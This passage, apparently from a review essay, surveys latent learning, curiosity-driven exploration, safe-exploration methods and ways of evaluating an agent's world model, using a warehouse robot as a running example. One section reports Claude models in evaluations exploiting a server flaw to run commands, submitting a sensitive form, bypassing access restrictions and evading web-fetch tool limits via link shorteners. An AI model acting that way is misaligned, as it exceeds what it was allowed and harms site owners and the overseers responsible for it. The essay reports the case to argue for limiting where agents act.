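Suppose the robot always goes from the entrance to a storeroom in two steps, and each step reduces the weight of a visit by 10 per cent. Then M, the weight of the storeroom visit as measured from the entrance, is 0.9² = 0.81. While the storeroom offers no reward, the value of being at the entrance is zero. If a delivery to the storeroom later becomes worth 10, the entrance's value rises to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 without another trip.

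However, M depends on where the agent chose to go. If the robot went to the storeroom on only one trip in ten, M would be 0.081 and the entrance would seem worth 0.81, although the storeroom is just as close. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses this kind of model to study why the way rats first experience a maze affects how fast they later learn to find a reward there. M also has no separate entry for a lock. If guards lock the storeroom, the robot has to relearn its expected visits from many places, whereas with a causal model it could change one variable.

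### Information that a trained network cannot use

Neural networks often fail at latent learning. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a network can store information in a form that works for the task it was trained on but not for a different one. A language model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but often cannot answer "Who taught Aristotle?" It can answer both if the sentence is in its context.

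In their codebook experiment, each codebook paired 40 input symbols with output symbols. The network saw every pair in the codebook's definition, but for some codebooks the training exercises never used certain pairs. It could later reproduce the definitions, and it could encode the unused symbols when given the definition, but it scored close to zero when it had to encode them from memory. Training had also required it to predict the definitions, so it had not simply ignored the pairs it did not need.

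The researchers then built a version of the rat experiments in which an agent moved through simulated mazes of connected rooms, seeing only a five-by-five patch of squares around itself. Each maze contained 20 objects, 15 of which served as goals during training. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to go to them, and which five were held out differed from maze to maze. After training, the researchers asked the agent to reach the 15 familiar goals from new starting points, and then to reach the five held-out objects.

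Some agents learned by reinforcement learning from images, and others by imitating the best routes, drawn as text. Both kinds were much worse at reaching the held-out objects than the familiar goals. Their scores were still above zero, partly because an agent can find an object just by searching the maze.

### Bringing back the original episode

In people and other animals, *episodic memory* stores particular experiences, such as yesterday's walk past a fire extinguisher. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for this kind of memory, impairs latent learning in some experiments. Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave their networks access to past episodes during both training and testing. With an episode in its context, a network can look for information it had no reason to use when the episode occurred.

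Retrieval nearly solved the codebook test and a test of reversed facts. In the mazes, it significantly helped the agents reach held-out objects, whether they had learned by reinforcement or imitation, but they still did much worse with these than with familiar goals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that planning a long series of moves from a memory is harder than looking up a fact.

The benefit came from what the episodes contained. Neither irrelevant episodes nor training the network on more data at a time helped much. The network also had to learn how to use a memory. Without training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, it scored only about 12 per cent on held-out reversals, even with retrieval. This suggests that some of the robot's training trips should include several goals, so that it practises using what it saw on the way to one goal to reach the next.

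The retrieval system was an *oracle*, meaning the researchers made sure it returned at least one relevant episode. In most tests they mixed in random episodes as distractors, but in the imitation version of the maze every retrieved route was relevant. A warehouse robot would have to find the useful episode itself. If someone asks for a fire extinguisher, the right record may be one of 10,000 trips, labeled "deliver box to room 12". The robot would also have to check that nobody has moved the extinguisher since.

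Retrieval has an advantage over preparing for every possible job, because the robot doesn't need to predict on Monday that it will need the extinguisher on Friday, provided it keeps Monday's record. An agent can instead practise in a world model when the new task arrives, as Sekar and colleagues' Plan2Explore did. The failures in the mazes came from networks that map a situation and a goal directly to an action, and an agent that plans with a good world model may avoid those failures.

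### Language models trained without reward

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report an effect in language models that they compare to Tolman's. They trained models on mathematics problems in two stages, first without rewards and then with them.

In the rewarded stage, a model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets a score called its *advantage*:

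advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. In the unrewarded stage, every answer gets an advantage of 1, so training makes all four more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference model.

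The table gives average scores over six mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Without reward | With reward throughout | Without reward, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

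Every model improved without reward, and two-stage training always scored slightly higher. But for Llama 3B, the 0.4-point lead depends on two small tests. Two-stage training scored 6.7 points higher on AIME24 (30 questions) and 5.0 points higher on AMC23 (40 questions), which is two more correct answers on each. On the other four tests, it averaged about 2.4 points lower. The scores are also the best averages reached during training, which favours trained models over untrained ones, because even random changes would sometimes raise the score.

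Xiong and colleagues think that the unrewarded stage lets a model organise its knowledge without a bias towards reward. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to present its answers better. Before training, Llama 8B scored 23.0 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while the smaller Llama 3B scored 45.6. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so something else, such as the format of its answers, probably lowered its score. Llama 8B scored 64.4 after the unrewarded stage. The Qwen models, which already did well on the test, changed by less than one point.

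Training could also raise scores by making the model more confident, without teaching it any new mathematics. If a model answers a question correctly on 60 per cent of its attempts, training that makes it give its most common answer more often might raise this to 90 per cent. The same training would make it worse on questions where its most common answer is wrong. Researchers could test this by sampling many answers to each question before and after training, and marking them in a way that ignores format. New knowledge should let the model solve problems that it previously got wrong on every attempt.

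The paper offers a theorem to explain the improvement. For each possible next token, the training objective leads to

new probability = min[(1 + ε) × current probability, τ × reference probability]

where ε limits the size of a step and τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem says that the new model is at least as good as the reference model, provided that the current model favours better tokens more strongly than the reference model does. This assumes much of what needs explaining. If the current and reference models are identical, as they usually are when such training starts, τ is 1 and the formula returns the same model. The theorem therefore does not explain how the improvement begins.

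The comparison with rats is weakest on the point most important to the proposal, because a rat in an unfamiliar maze receives information from outside itself, while a model that trains on its own answers to mathematics problems does not. Xiong and colleagues also studied models that operate computers and phones, which do get outside information from the screen, but the mathematics results provide little evidence about exploring new regions.

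### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) is much closer to the rat experiments. The MIT researchers put 13 agents on separate, identical copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each and gave them no task. Each agent, called Eko, was the coding assistant Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.7. It received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

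The island had hills, a high point called the Spire, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock. If the rock hit something hard enough, new cubes appeared, but nobody told the agents this. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared each agent's context. The model's weights never changed, so the agent kept only its files, including a log of events and notes on what it had learned.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, invented sports and ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block it threw while jumping went unusually high. It suspected that its own speed was added to the block's, predicted that a block thrown while falling would not go as far, and confirmed this. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

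To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents with empty memory files. Every agent attempted four tasks, with an hour and a fresh copy of the island for each.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
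| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | About the same, and every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

The two groups had the same model and instructions, so the difference must come from the memory files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the files of three selected agents and running each task five times. When they erased every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other tasks did not change. Another agent, without its notes on the jumping throw, took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it put more objects on the Spire in the other task, probably because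 it went back to a slower, more reliable method.

These notes served the same purpose as the oracle in the maze experiments, but the agents wrote and consulted them without help. Writing down a general rule, such as "a hard throw of the rock makes cubes", also avoids having to find one useful trip among thousands. However, an agent has to decide what to write before it knows what it will need.

The agents' curiosity came partly from Cloos and colleagues, who put a file in each agent's workspace that described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. To see how much the behaviour depended on this file, they ran five more agents without it and with a shorter prompt, but the tests of learning used the 13 agents that had the file. The agents without experience also had the file, so it can't explain why the experienced agents did better.

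The main comparison was between 30 hours of experience and none. It shows that the agents could reuse what they had learned, but not that choosing their own activities taught them more than 30 hours of random actions or assigned exercises would have. Some of the learning was not strictly latent. For example, eight agents had already climbed the Spire, so they had practised part of the later task of putting objects on it. Because the tests took place on the same island, with the same physics, the agents never had to decide whether their notes were out of date. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at UC Berkeley, was impressed but thought evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour was still lacking, according to Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026).

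Some of the notes were wrong or incomplete. One agent wrote that it should stack blocks by throwing them because placing them was unreliable. It was among the weakest tower builders, and erasing this belief significantly increased the height of its towers. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it stayed on the ground for all 30 hours and throughout the tests. A third credited the ring's longer flight to its aerodynamic shape, but the island has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared throws that were not alike.

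An agent that trusts such a note has little reason to repeat the experiment that would correct it, and the agents rarely deleted anything. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their discoveries, since they made different mistakes. For example, a warehouse robot that believed a door could not be opened could learn from one that had opened it. Sharing would not correct a mistake every robot had made, and it could spread a false belief if the robots copied each other's notes without testing them.

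## Keeping exploration safe

An exploring agent learns most where its world model is least reliable, but it has to use that same model to predict which actions there are dangerous. The warehouse robot knows that a hard push won't damage a door in the east wing. It could learn much more in the basement, but it doesn't know whether opening a valve there would drain the tank or flood the floor. Mantiuk and colleagues' information-gain agent had this problem when it slid into lava while studying the ice.

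An agent can use its uncertainty to judge when to be careful, but only about dangers its model includes. A robot may be certain of a false assumption that it has never tested.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each new region carries a 0.1 per cent chance of irreversible harm, such as a fall down a lift shaft. Over 1,000 regions, the chance of harm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

or about 63 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the robot would need a risk of about 0.001 per cent per region, which is a hundred times lower.

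A robot can't safely measure the risk of irreversible harm by experience. It would need about 3,000 harmless visits to a region to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per visit was below 0.1 per cent. If the risk were exactly 0.1 per cent, the robot would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving that many visits. It therefore has to learn about such harm mostly from other sources, such as people, simulators or smaller accidents it can recover from.

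An agent can explore forever at a low total risk of harm only if the risk per region falls quickly enough. If the k-th region carried a risk of 0.1/k² per cent, the total would never exceed 0.17 per cent. If the risk were 0.1/k per cent, harm would eventually be certain, although it would probably take an astronomically long time.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved what happens to asymptotically optimal agents without that assumption.

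The agent must do well in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time and never restart. The *value* of its behaviour is its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, this value approaches the best value possible from the agent's current situation. The standard is lenient in one respect, because a robot at the bottom of a lift shaft meets it if no action would increase the robot's expected reward.

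The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. The agent's own destruction, for example, becomes inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again meets a recognisable situation in which it could destroy itself with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

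The proof considers any course of action, such as driving down an unlit ramp:

1. Suppose the agent has driven down the ramp n times and will never do so again, although it keeps passing the ramp.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the true one exactly, except that the next trip down the ramp leads to maximal reward forever.
3. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments. If it never takes that trip, it falls short of the best possible value in the second environment forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.
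4. The agent must therefore take the trip. The same argument applies after every later trip, so it drives down the ramp infinitely often.
5. If each trip has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n trips is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

The "no heaven" assumption matters in step 3 because an agent that already received nearly maximal reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the ramp. Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the best value only on average over time.

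Choosing informative experiments doesn't avoid the problem. Two of the agents the theorem covers, BayesExp and Inq, explore according to expected information gain, which is in principle the best criterion for the proposal. Both agents continue to explore indefinitely, though less and less often.

The theorem gives no bound on when the agent will be destroyed, which could be long after any real robot had worn out. It also assumes that the agent treats every computable environment as possible. A warehouse robot that considers only ordinary buildings can rule out a paradise at the bottom of the ramp, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But this robot is safe only if its assumptions about buildings are right. The proposed agent also explores for as long as it operates, since locks and hinges can change at any time. The proof relies on this kind of continued exploration, and the agent will keep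 doing it unless something stops it from repeating dangerous experiments.

### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. At first, the agent believes there is a 25 per cent chance that the second action will give a reward immediately and a 50 per cent chance that it never will. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent.

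If the agent tries the second action once and goes back to the first if it fails, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 it would get by never trying. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never pay, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. From then on it always chooses the first action.

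Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for the agent to stop exploring. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and never tested it. But if the second action started to give reward at step 101, the agent would never find out, and this is the kind of change the proposal is meant to help an agent notice. Stopping doesn't make the agent safe either, because a familiar action can become dangerous when the world changes.

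### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows the building. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which keeps probabilities for rival models of the environment and of the mentor's behavior. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor take over for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it takes the action that looks best according to its beliefs.

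Mentee's probability of handing control to its mentor provably approaches zero, and in the long run Mentee provably does at least as well as the mentor. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn.

They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of its steps.

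The proof covers Mentee's reward but not its safety. A mistaken belief can still lead Mentee into a trap when it acts on its own. The exact calculation is also impractical, because Mentee considers every computable environment. Using Mentee would also limit the proposal, because Mentee deliberately explores only where the mentor would go. If the warehouse staff avoid the basement, the robot may never learn how the pump works.

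### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Mentee's difficult calculation with a simpler rule, under which the agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any the mentor has already advised on.

In their model, the agent makes T decisions, each with some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities, just as a robot can observe whether it has crashed but not how likely a crash was. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

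The agent needs some way to apply advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. If a gentle push is right for a 40-kilogram door, for example, it should be nearly as safe for a 41-kilogram one.

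This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of its decisions becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another.

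Suppose a line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections, with two possible actions and L = 1. A wrong action then causes a catastrophe at most 0.005 per cent of the time, and 0.0025 per cent on average. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Half its guesses are wrong, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

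The agent can do much better if the mentor follows one of a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy a weight.
2. Occasionally ask the mentor at random, and reduce the weight of any policy that would have acted differently.
3. The rest of the time, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see what it recommends.
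4. Take that action if the mentor has recommended it in a similar situation. If not, ask.

Step 2 limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and step 4 limits how dangerous each one can be. Both the agent's regret and the share of decisions on which it asks approach zero as T grows.

### What the help costs

The number of requests depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. In the 2024 paper, requests grow at most in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduced this bound to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows both bounds for a million decisions, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms left out.

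| Measurements per situation | Share of decisions with a request, 2024 | Share of decisions with a request, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

The formulas are worst-case limits, so a real robot might ask much less often. But with ten measurements, the 2025 share would fall to 1 per cent only after 10⁴⁴ decisions. A robot that works from camera images would need a very short description of what it sees for these guarantees to be useful.

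The 2024 algorithm was designed only to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor, on average, while asking for help less and less often. The proof allows for irreversible actions and infinitely many states, and nobody has to reset the agent after a mistake. To show why the agent needs help, they give the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, no algorithm can determine which action is better.

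In these results, part of the limit on an agent's requests for help grows with the n-th power of the distance between the most different situations it meets, where n is the number of measurements. With ten measurements, doubling that distance multiplies this part by 1,024, so a robot that looks for unfamiliar places may need far more help than one that stays on its delivery routes.

The other is that the mentor's policy never changes, and local generalization limits how much the dangers can change. If somebody replaces a light door with a heavy one that looks the same, the robot will treat the situation as familiar and won't ask for help. It could add the time since it last received advice as another measurement, so that old advice gradually stopped counting as similar. But with every added measurement, the robot would have to ask for help more often.

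*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) deals with states that a robot can't leave by itself, such as when its arm has pushed an object off the table. The algorithm learns to recognise and avoid these states, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. On a set of control tasks, it needed less data and fewer human interventions than existing methods. Because help comes only after the mistake, the method suits mistakes that are easy to undo, such as dropping a box, but not those that cause lasting damage, such as flooding a basement.

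### Constraints and shields

A designer can also forbid certain actions. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that would break a rule. Some rules are easy to check, such as a speed limit near people. A rule against flooding the basement is much harder to check, because the shield has to predict what the valve does, and its model of the valve may be no better than the robot's.

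Some methods guarantee that an agent will obey safety constraints that it doesn't know at the start. Plaut and colleagues discuss two that require the agent to begin with a policy that is already safe by some margin, return to its starting point periodically, and be able to observe how unsafe its actions were. A robot in an unfamiliar basement may meet none of these conditions.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) dealt with uncertainty about the environment by sampling several possible models of how it behaves and requiring the agent to satisfy the safety constraints under all of them. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on real robots.

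Sampling more models makes the robot less likely to overlook a hazard it considers possible. Suppose it believes there is a 5 per cent chance that the basement floor is oily. If it draws 20 models independently, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them includes oil. With 100 models, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. Drawing more models doesn't help if the robot has never considered oil, because none of them will include it.

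### Growing outward from a safe area

An agent can instead begin in an area it knows is safe and extend that area gradually. The data it collects near the edge make its model more accurate, which lets it show that a little more of the surroundings is safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats expanding the safe zone and refining the model as one process. Its algorithm provably never shrinks the safe zone or makes the model less certain, and it eventually reaches an equilibrium where neither can improve. On classic control tasks, it reached equilibrium within a few iterations and never violated a constraint.

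This seems the best of these methods for dangers that increase gradually, such as a ramp that gets steeper. It is less useful for a locked room, since the robot learns little about what is inside by driving closer to the door. The robot may also never reach a safe area that lies beyond a dangerous one. If the world changes, part of the zone may become unsafe, so an agent that looks for change would sometimes have to shrink its zone as well as extend it.

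### Reversibility checks, budgets and approval

The robot could take only actions after which it can probably return to its present state, a method that Cohen and colleagues mention. Plaut and colleagues describe a method for learning which changes are reversible from the order of events in an agent's records. If unbroken lamps always come before broken ones, the agent infers that it can't repair a lamp. This method has no formal guarantee on regret, and the records won't help with a kind of accident that has never happened.

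Almost everything a robot does is irreversible in some small way, since even pushing a door wears its hinges a little, so someone has to decide which changes matter. If a reversibility check covers only the robot's own position, the robot could open a valve, return to where it started and pass the check, even though water from the valve is flooding the basement.

A budget limits the number of experiments or their total risk. With a risk budget of 1 per cent, the robot could visit about ten regions if it estimated the risk of harm at 0.1 per cent each. But if the true risk were 0.5 per cent each, the ten visits would have a 4.9 per cent chance of causing harm. A limit on the number of experiments doesn't depend on the robot's estimates, and it encourages the robot to choose informative experiments. But it doesn't make any single experiment safer, and one may be enough to cause a disaster.

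Human approval can reduce the risk of each experiment. If a person catches nine in ten of the harmful actions in the 1,000-region example, the total risk falls from 63 to about 9.5 per cent. That is still too high if the harm would be serious, and somebody has to review every proposal.

Approval also requires a person to recognise a dangerous plan, which is harder than not choosing it. Cohen and colleagues point out that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. A warehouse manager would never think of starting the pump with the drain closed and the alarm disconnected, but might approve each step if the robot proposed it. The robot may therefore be safer asking what the manager would do than asking permission for its own idea. Where people can reliably recognise danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer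 to give them a veto, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

### Exploring in a simulator or in imagination

A robot can crash any number of times in a simulator without breaking anything. It can also explore in its own world model, as Plan2Explore does.

Agents like this usually begin each imagined sequence of actions from a state they have observed. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) instead trains a generator to propose starting states that are physically plausible but that the agent understands poorly, so the agent can practise in situations it has never reached. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the agent learned 1.67 times as fast on average as the DreamerV3 agent, and up to 8.8 times as fast where rewards were rare.

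The advantage varied a lot between tasks. With imagined sequences of ten steps, *Mind Dreamer* needed about 145,000 steps to learn to make the simulated cheetah run, compared with 452,000 for DreamerV3. On an easy task of turning an object with a finger, it needed 465,000 steps and DreamerV3 only 77,000. Across twelve of the tasks, it was faster on six and slower on six.

Faster learning of this kind comes from making better use of what the agent's world model already contains. The robot can't learn by imagination whether the pump fills the tank, because the imagined pump does whatever the model predicts. It can find where its models disagree, which helps it choose a real experiment, and it can rule out plans that would be dangerous under every model. But it can't discover a danger that its models leave out. For example, if they contain no oil, the robot could still slip on its first real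 trip across the basement, however often it had practised the crossing in imagination.

A hand-built simulator has the same weakness, although it may include dangers the robot has never met. It can also contain things that don't exist outside it. On the simulated island, Claude agents discovered a jumping throw that the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. A robot that learned such a trick in simulation could injure somebody by trying it in a warehouse.

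### Limiting where an agent can act

A recent case shows why it matters where agents are allowed to act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described actions that its Claude models took on real websites and servers, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. In others, it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

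*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These agents were pursuing tasks, not exploring out of curiosity, so the case is not evidence about how dangerous curiosity is. It is relevant only to deciding where an agent may act. If an agent has no connection to real websites, its mistakes can't affect them, whatever its reasons for acting. However, the agent also can't learn how those websites respond.

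A robot can also explore in settings between a simulator and the open world. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of parents, who try to arrange surroundings where a child may break an arm but not a neck. A warehouse could set aside a room with real doors and locks and a small water tank over a drain, where people could repair anything the robot broke. The robot would learn from real accidents there, including some nobody had thought to simulate. It would still need a mentor on its first trips to the basement, because it can't learn everything a large tank can do from a small one.

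## Judging whether exploration improved the model

Suppose the warehouse robot has spent a month exploring the west wing and the basement, and its manager wants to know whether its world model has improved. The easiest check is how often its predictions come true during the day, but this can mislead because the robot chooses where it spends the day.

Suppose the robot predicts 98 per cent of outcomes correctly in familiar rooms and 60 per cent in unfamiliar ones. If it makes nine-tenths of its predictions in familiar rooms, its overall accuracy is 94 per cent. It then starts to explore, makes half its predictions in unfamiliar rooms, and improves its accuracy there to 75 per cent. Its overall accuracy drops to 86.5 per cent, although its model is now better. The robot could have kept its overall accuracy higher by staying mostly in familiar rooms.

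### Two models that fit the same data

Giving every robot the same observations to predict would remove this bias, but a wrong causal model can still get a perfect score. In the earlier example of locks and doors, A = 1 means a door is unlocked and B = 1 means it opens when pushed. In the true model, P(A=1) = 0.5, P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9 and P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.2. The reversed model treats the door opening as the cause of it being unlocked.

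Both models give the same probability to every combination of A and B, so their average surprise (−log₂ p) is also the same, 1.6 bits per door.

Suppose an engineer winches doors open whether or not they are locked, which is do(B=1), and then checks the locks. Forcing a door open doesn't change what the guards did earlier, so half the doors are still unlocked. The reversed model treats the doors as if opening them unlocks them, so it predicts a 0.82 probability that a door is unlocked, the same as for doors that open when pushed. The table shows the model's errors for all four possible interventions.

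| Intervention | Quantity predicted | True value | Reversed model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(B=1), force the door open | P(A=1) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| do(B=0), wedge the door shut | P(A=1) | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| do(A=1), unlock the door | P(B=1) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| do(A=0), lock the door | P(B=1) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The average, 0.35, is the reversed model's *interventional error*, while the true model's is zero. A dozen forced doors would typically be enough to favour the true model by more than 20 to 1, because the reversed model's average surprise is 1.37 bits per door, compared with 1 bit for the true model.

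If the robot has already run experiments like these, its own record contains useful evidence. But the record covers only the interventions the robot chose to try, and its model may be wrong about the others.

### What to measure

Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the robot on *held-out interventions*, which it never carried out while learning. They might ask it to predict what happens when someone drains the tank or disconnects the alarm. The result depends heavily on which interventions they choose. If they ask fifty questions about doors and one about the pump, a robot that makes no errors on the doors and an error of 0.5 on the pump has an average error of about 0.01, which looks excellent. Someone must also carry out each intervention to check the prediction, which is easy in a simulator but not with a real tank.

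Another measure compares the learned causal graph with the true one. The usual distance is the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to make the two match. The reversed door model has a distance of 1. Suppose damp air, present on half of all days, raises the chance that a door sticks from 50 to 52 per cent. Reversing that arrow also gives a distance of 1, although the interventional error is only about 0.01. The distance doesn't depend on the probabilities, so a model with every arrow right and every probability wrong would have a distance of zero.

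Graph distance also requires evaluators to know the true graph, and the robot's variables have to correspond to the variables in that graph. Even then, a more accurate graph may not lead to better decisions. When Song and Cai gave household agents graphs with a larger share of correct arrows, the agents' success rates showed no clear trend.

The proposal's promise is that exploration will help when conditions change, and regret after a new shift tests this directly. The manager could fit card readers and compare the robot's deliveries with those of a robot that already knows about them. Run and Ding argue that average reward is not enough to establish that an agent has adapted. Among the measures they recommend is *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent with the best policy at each moment:

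dynamic regret = Σ (best possible expected score at time t − agent's expected score at time t)

Two agents can have the same total dynamic regret even if a change in the environment affected only one of them. Suppose two robots each make 10,000 deliveries, and the locks change halfway through. One fails only on the first 100 deliveries after the change, while the other fails once in every hundred deliveries throughout. Both succeed 99 per cent of the time, and if perfect delivery was possible, both have a dynamic regret of 100 deliveries. Evaluators would need to plot performance before and after the change to tell them apart. Run and Ding also recommend measuring recovery after a shift and testing how much an agent is misled by outdated evidence in its context.

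Low regret after a single shift is weak evidence of a causal model. An open corridor may let the robot avoid the doors, or the shift may not affect anything its model represents incorrectly. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under a large set of shifts, so a test should include many. Some should change mechanisms that the robot had no reason to use before, because the test would otherwise miss latent learning.

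Finally, evaluators can count how many interactions the robot needed, because each push or visit takes time and may cause damage. But the count treats a five-second push and a day-long experiment on the tank as equal, and it ignores the computation used to choose each interaction. A low count also means little by itself, since a robot that stops after ten pushes may have learned nothing. Plotting interventional error against the number of interactions would show both how accurate the model became and how many interactions that took, as long as the plot includes any experience the robot had before the test.

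### Separating better data from better learning

An agent may improve on all these measures for reasons unrelated to where it explored, such as more data or a better learning method. The basic control is an agent that explores at random with the same budget and learning method. In a second control, which psychologists call a yoked control, a *passive learner* that makes no choices of its own receives the active agent's data.

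Suppose evaluators try every combination of data and learning method, and get these interventional errors:

| Learning method | Data from directed exploration | Data from random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| The active agent's method | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| An ordinary method | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Directed exploration halves the error with either learning method. The active agent's learning method cuts the error by a third with either kind of data. If a paper reported only the best and worst combinations, readers would see a threefold reduction in error and might credit all of it to directed exploration.

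The passive learner needs a record that shows which variables the agent set and which it merely observed. Without this, it can't distinguish a green lamp that a guard switched on from a green bulb that the robot screwed in. The comparison can also be unfair to the passive learner, because the active agent chose experiments to fill gaps in its own model. A passive learner with different gaps may gain less from the same data even if its learning method is just as good. Repeating the test with passive learners that start from different models would show how much this matters. (An exact copy of the active agent, fed the same data in the same order, would simply end up with the same model.)

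Many experiments lack even the first control. The island study by Cloos and colleagues, for instance, compared 30 hours of experience with none.

An agent that only pursues its task is also a useful comparison, because its failed plans expose mistakes in its model. Courtis and colleagues call this "goal-directed falsification". OPINE-World raised its language model's score from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent, and it kept nearly three-quarters of that gain without uncertainty-guided exploration.

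### How strong random exploration can be

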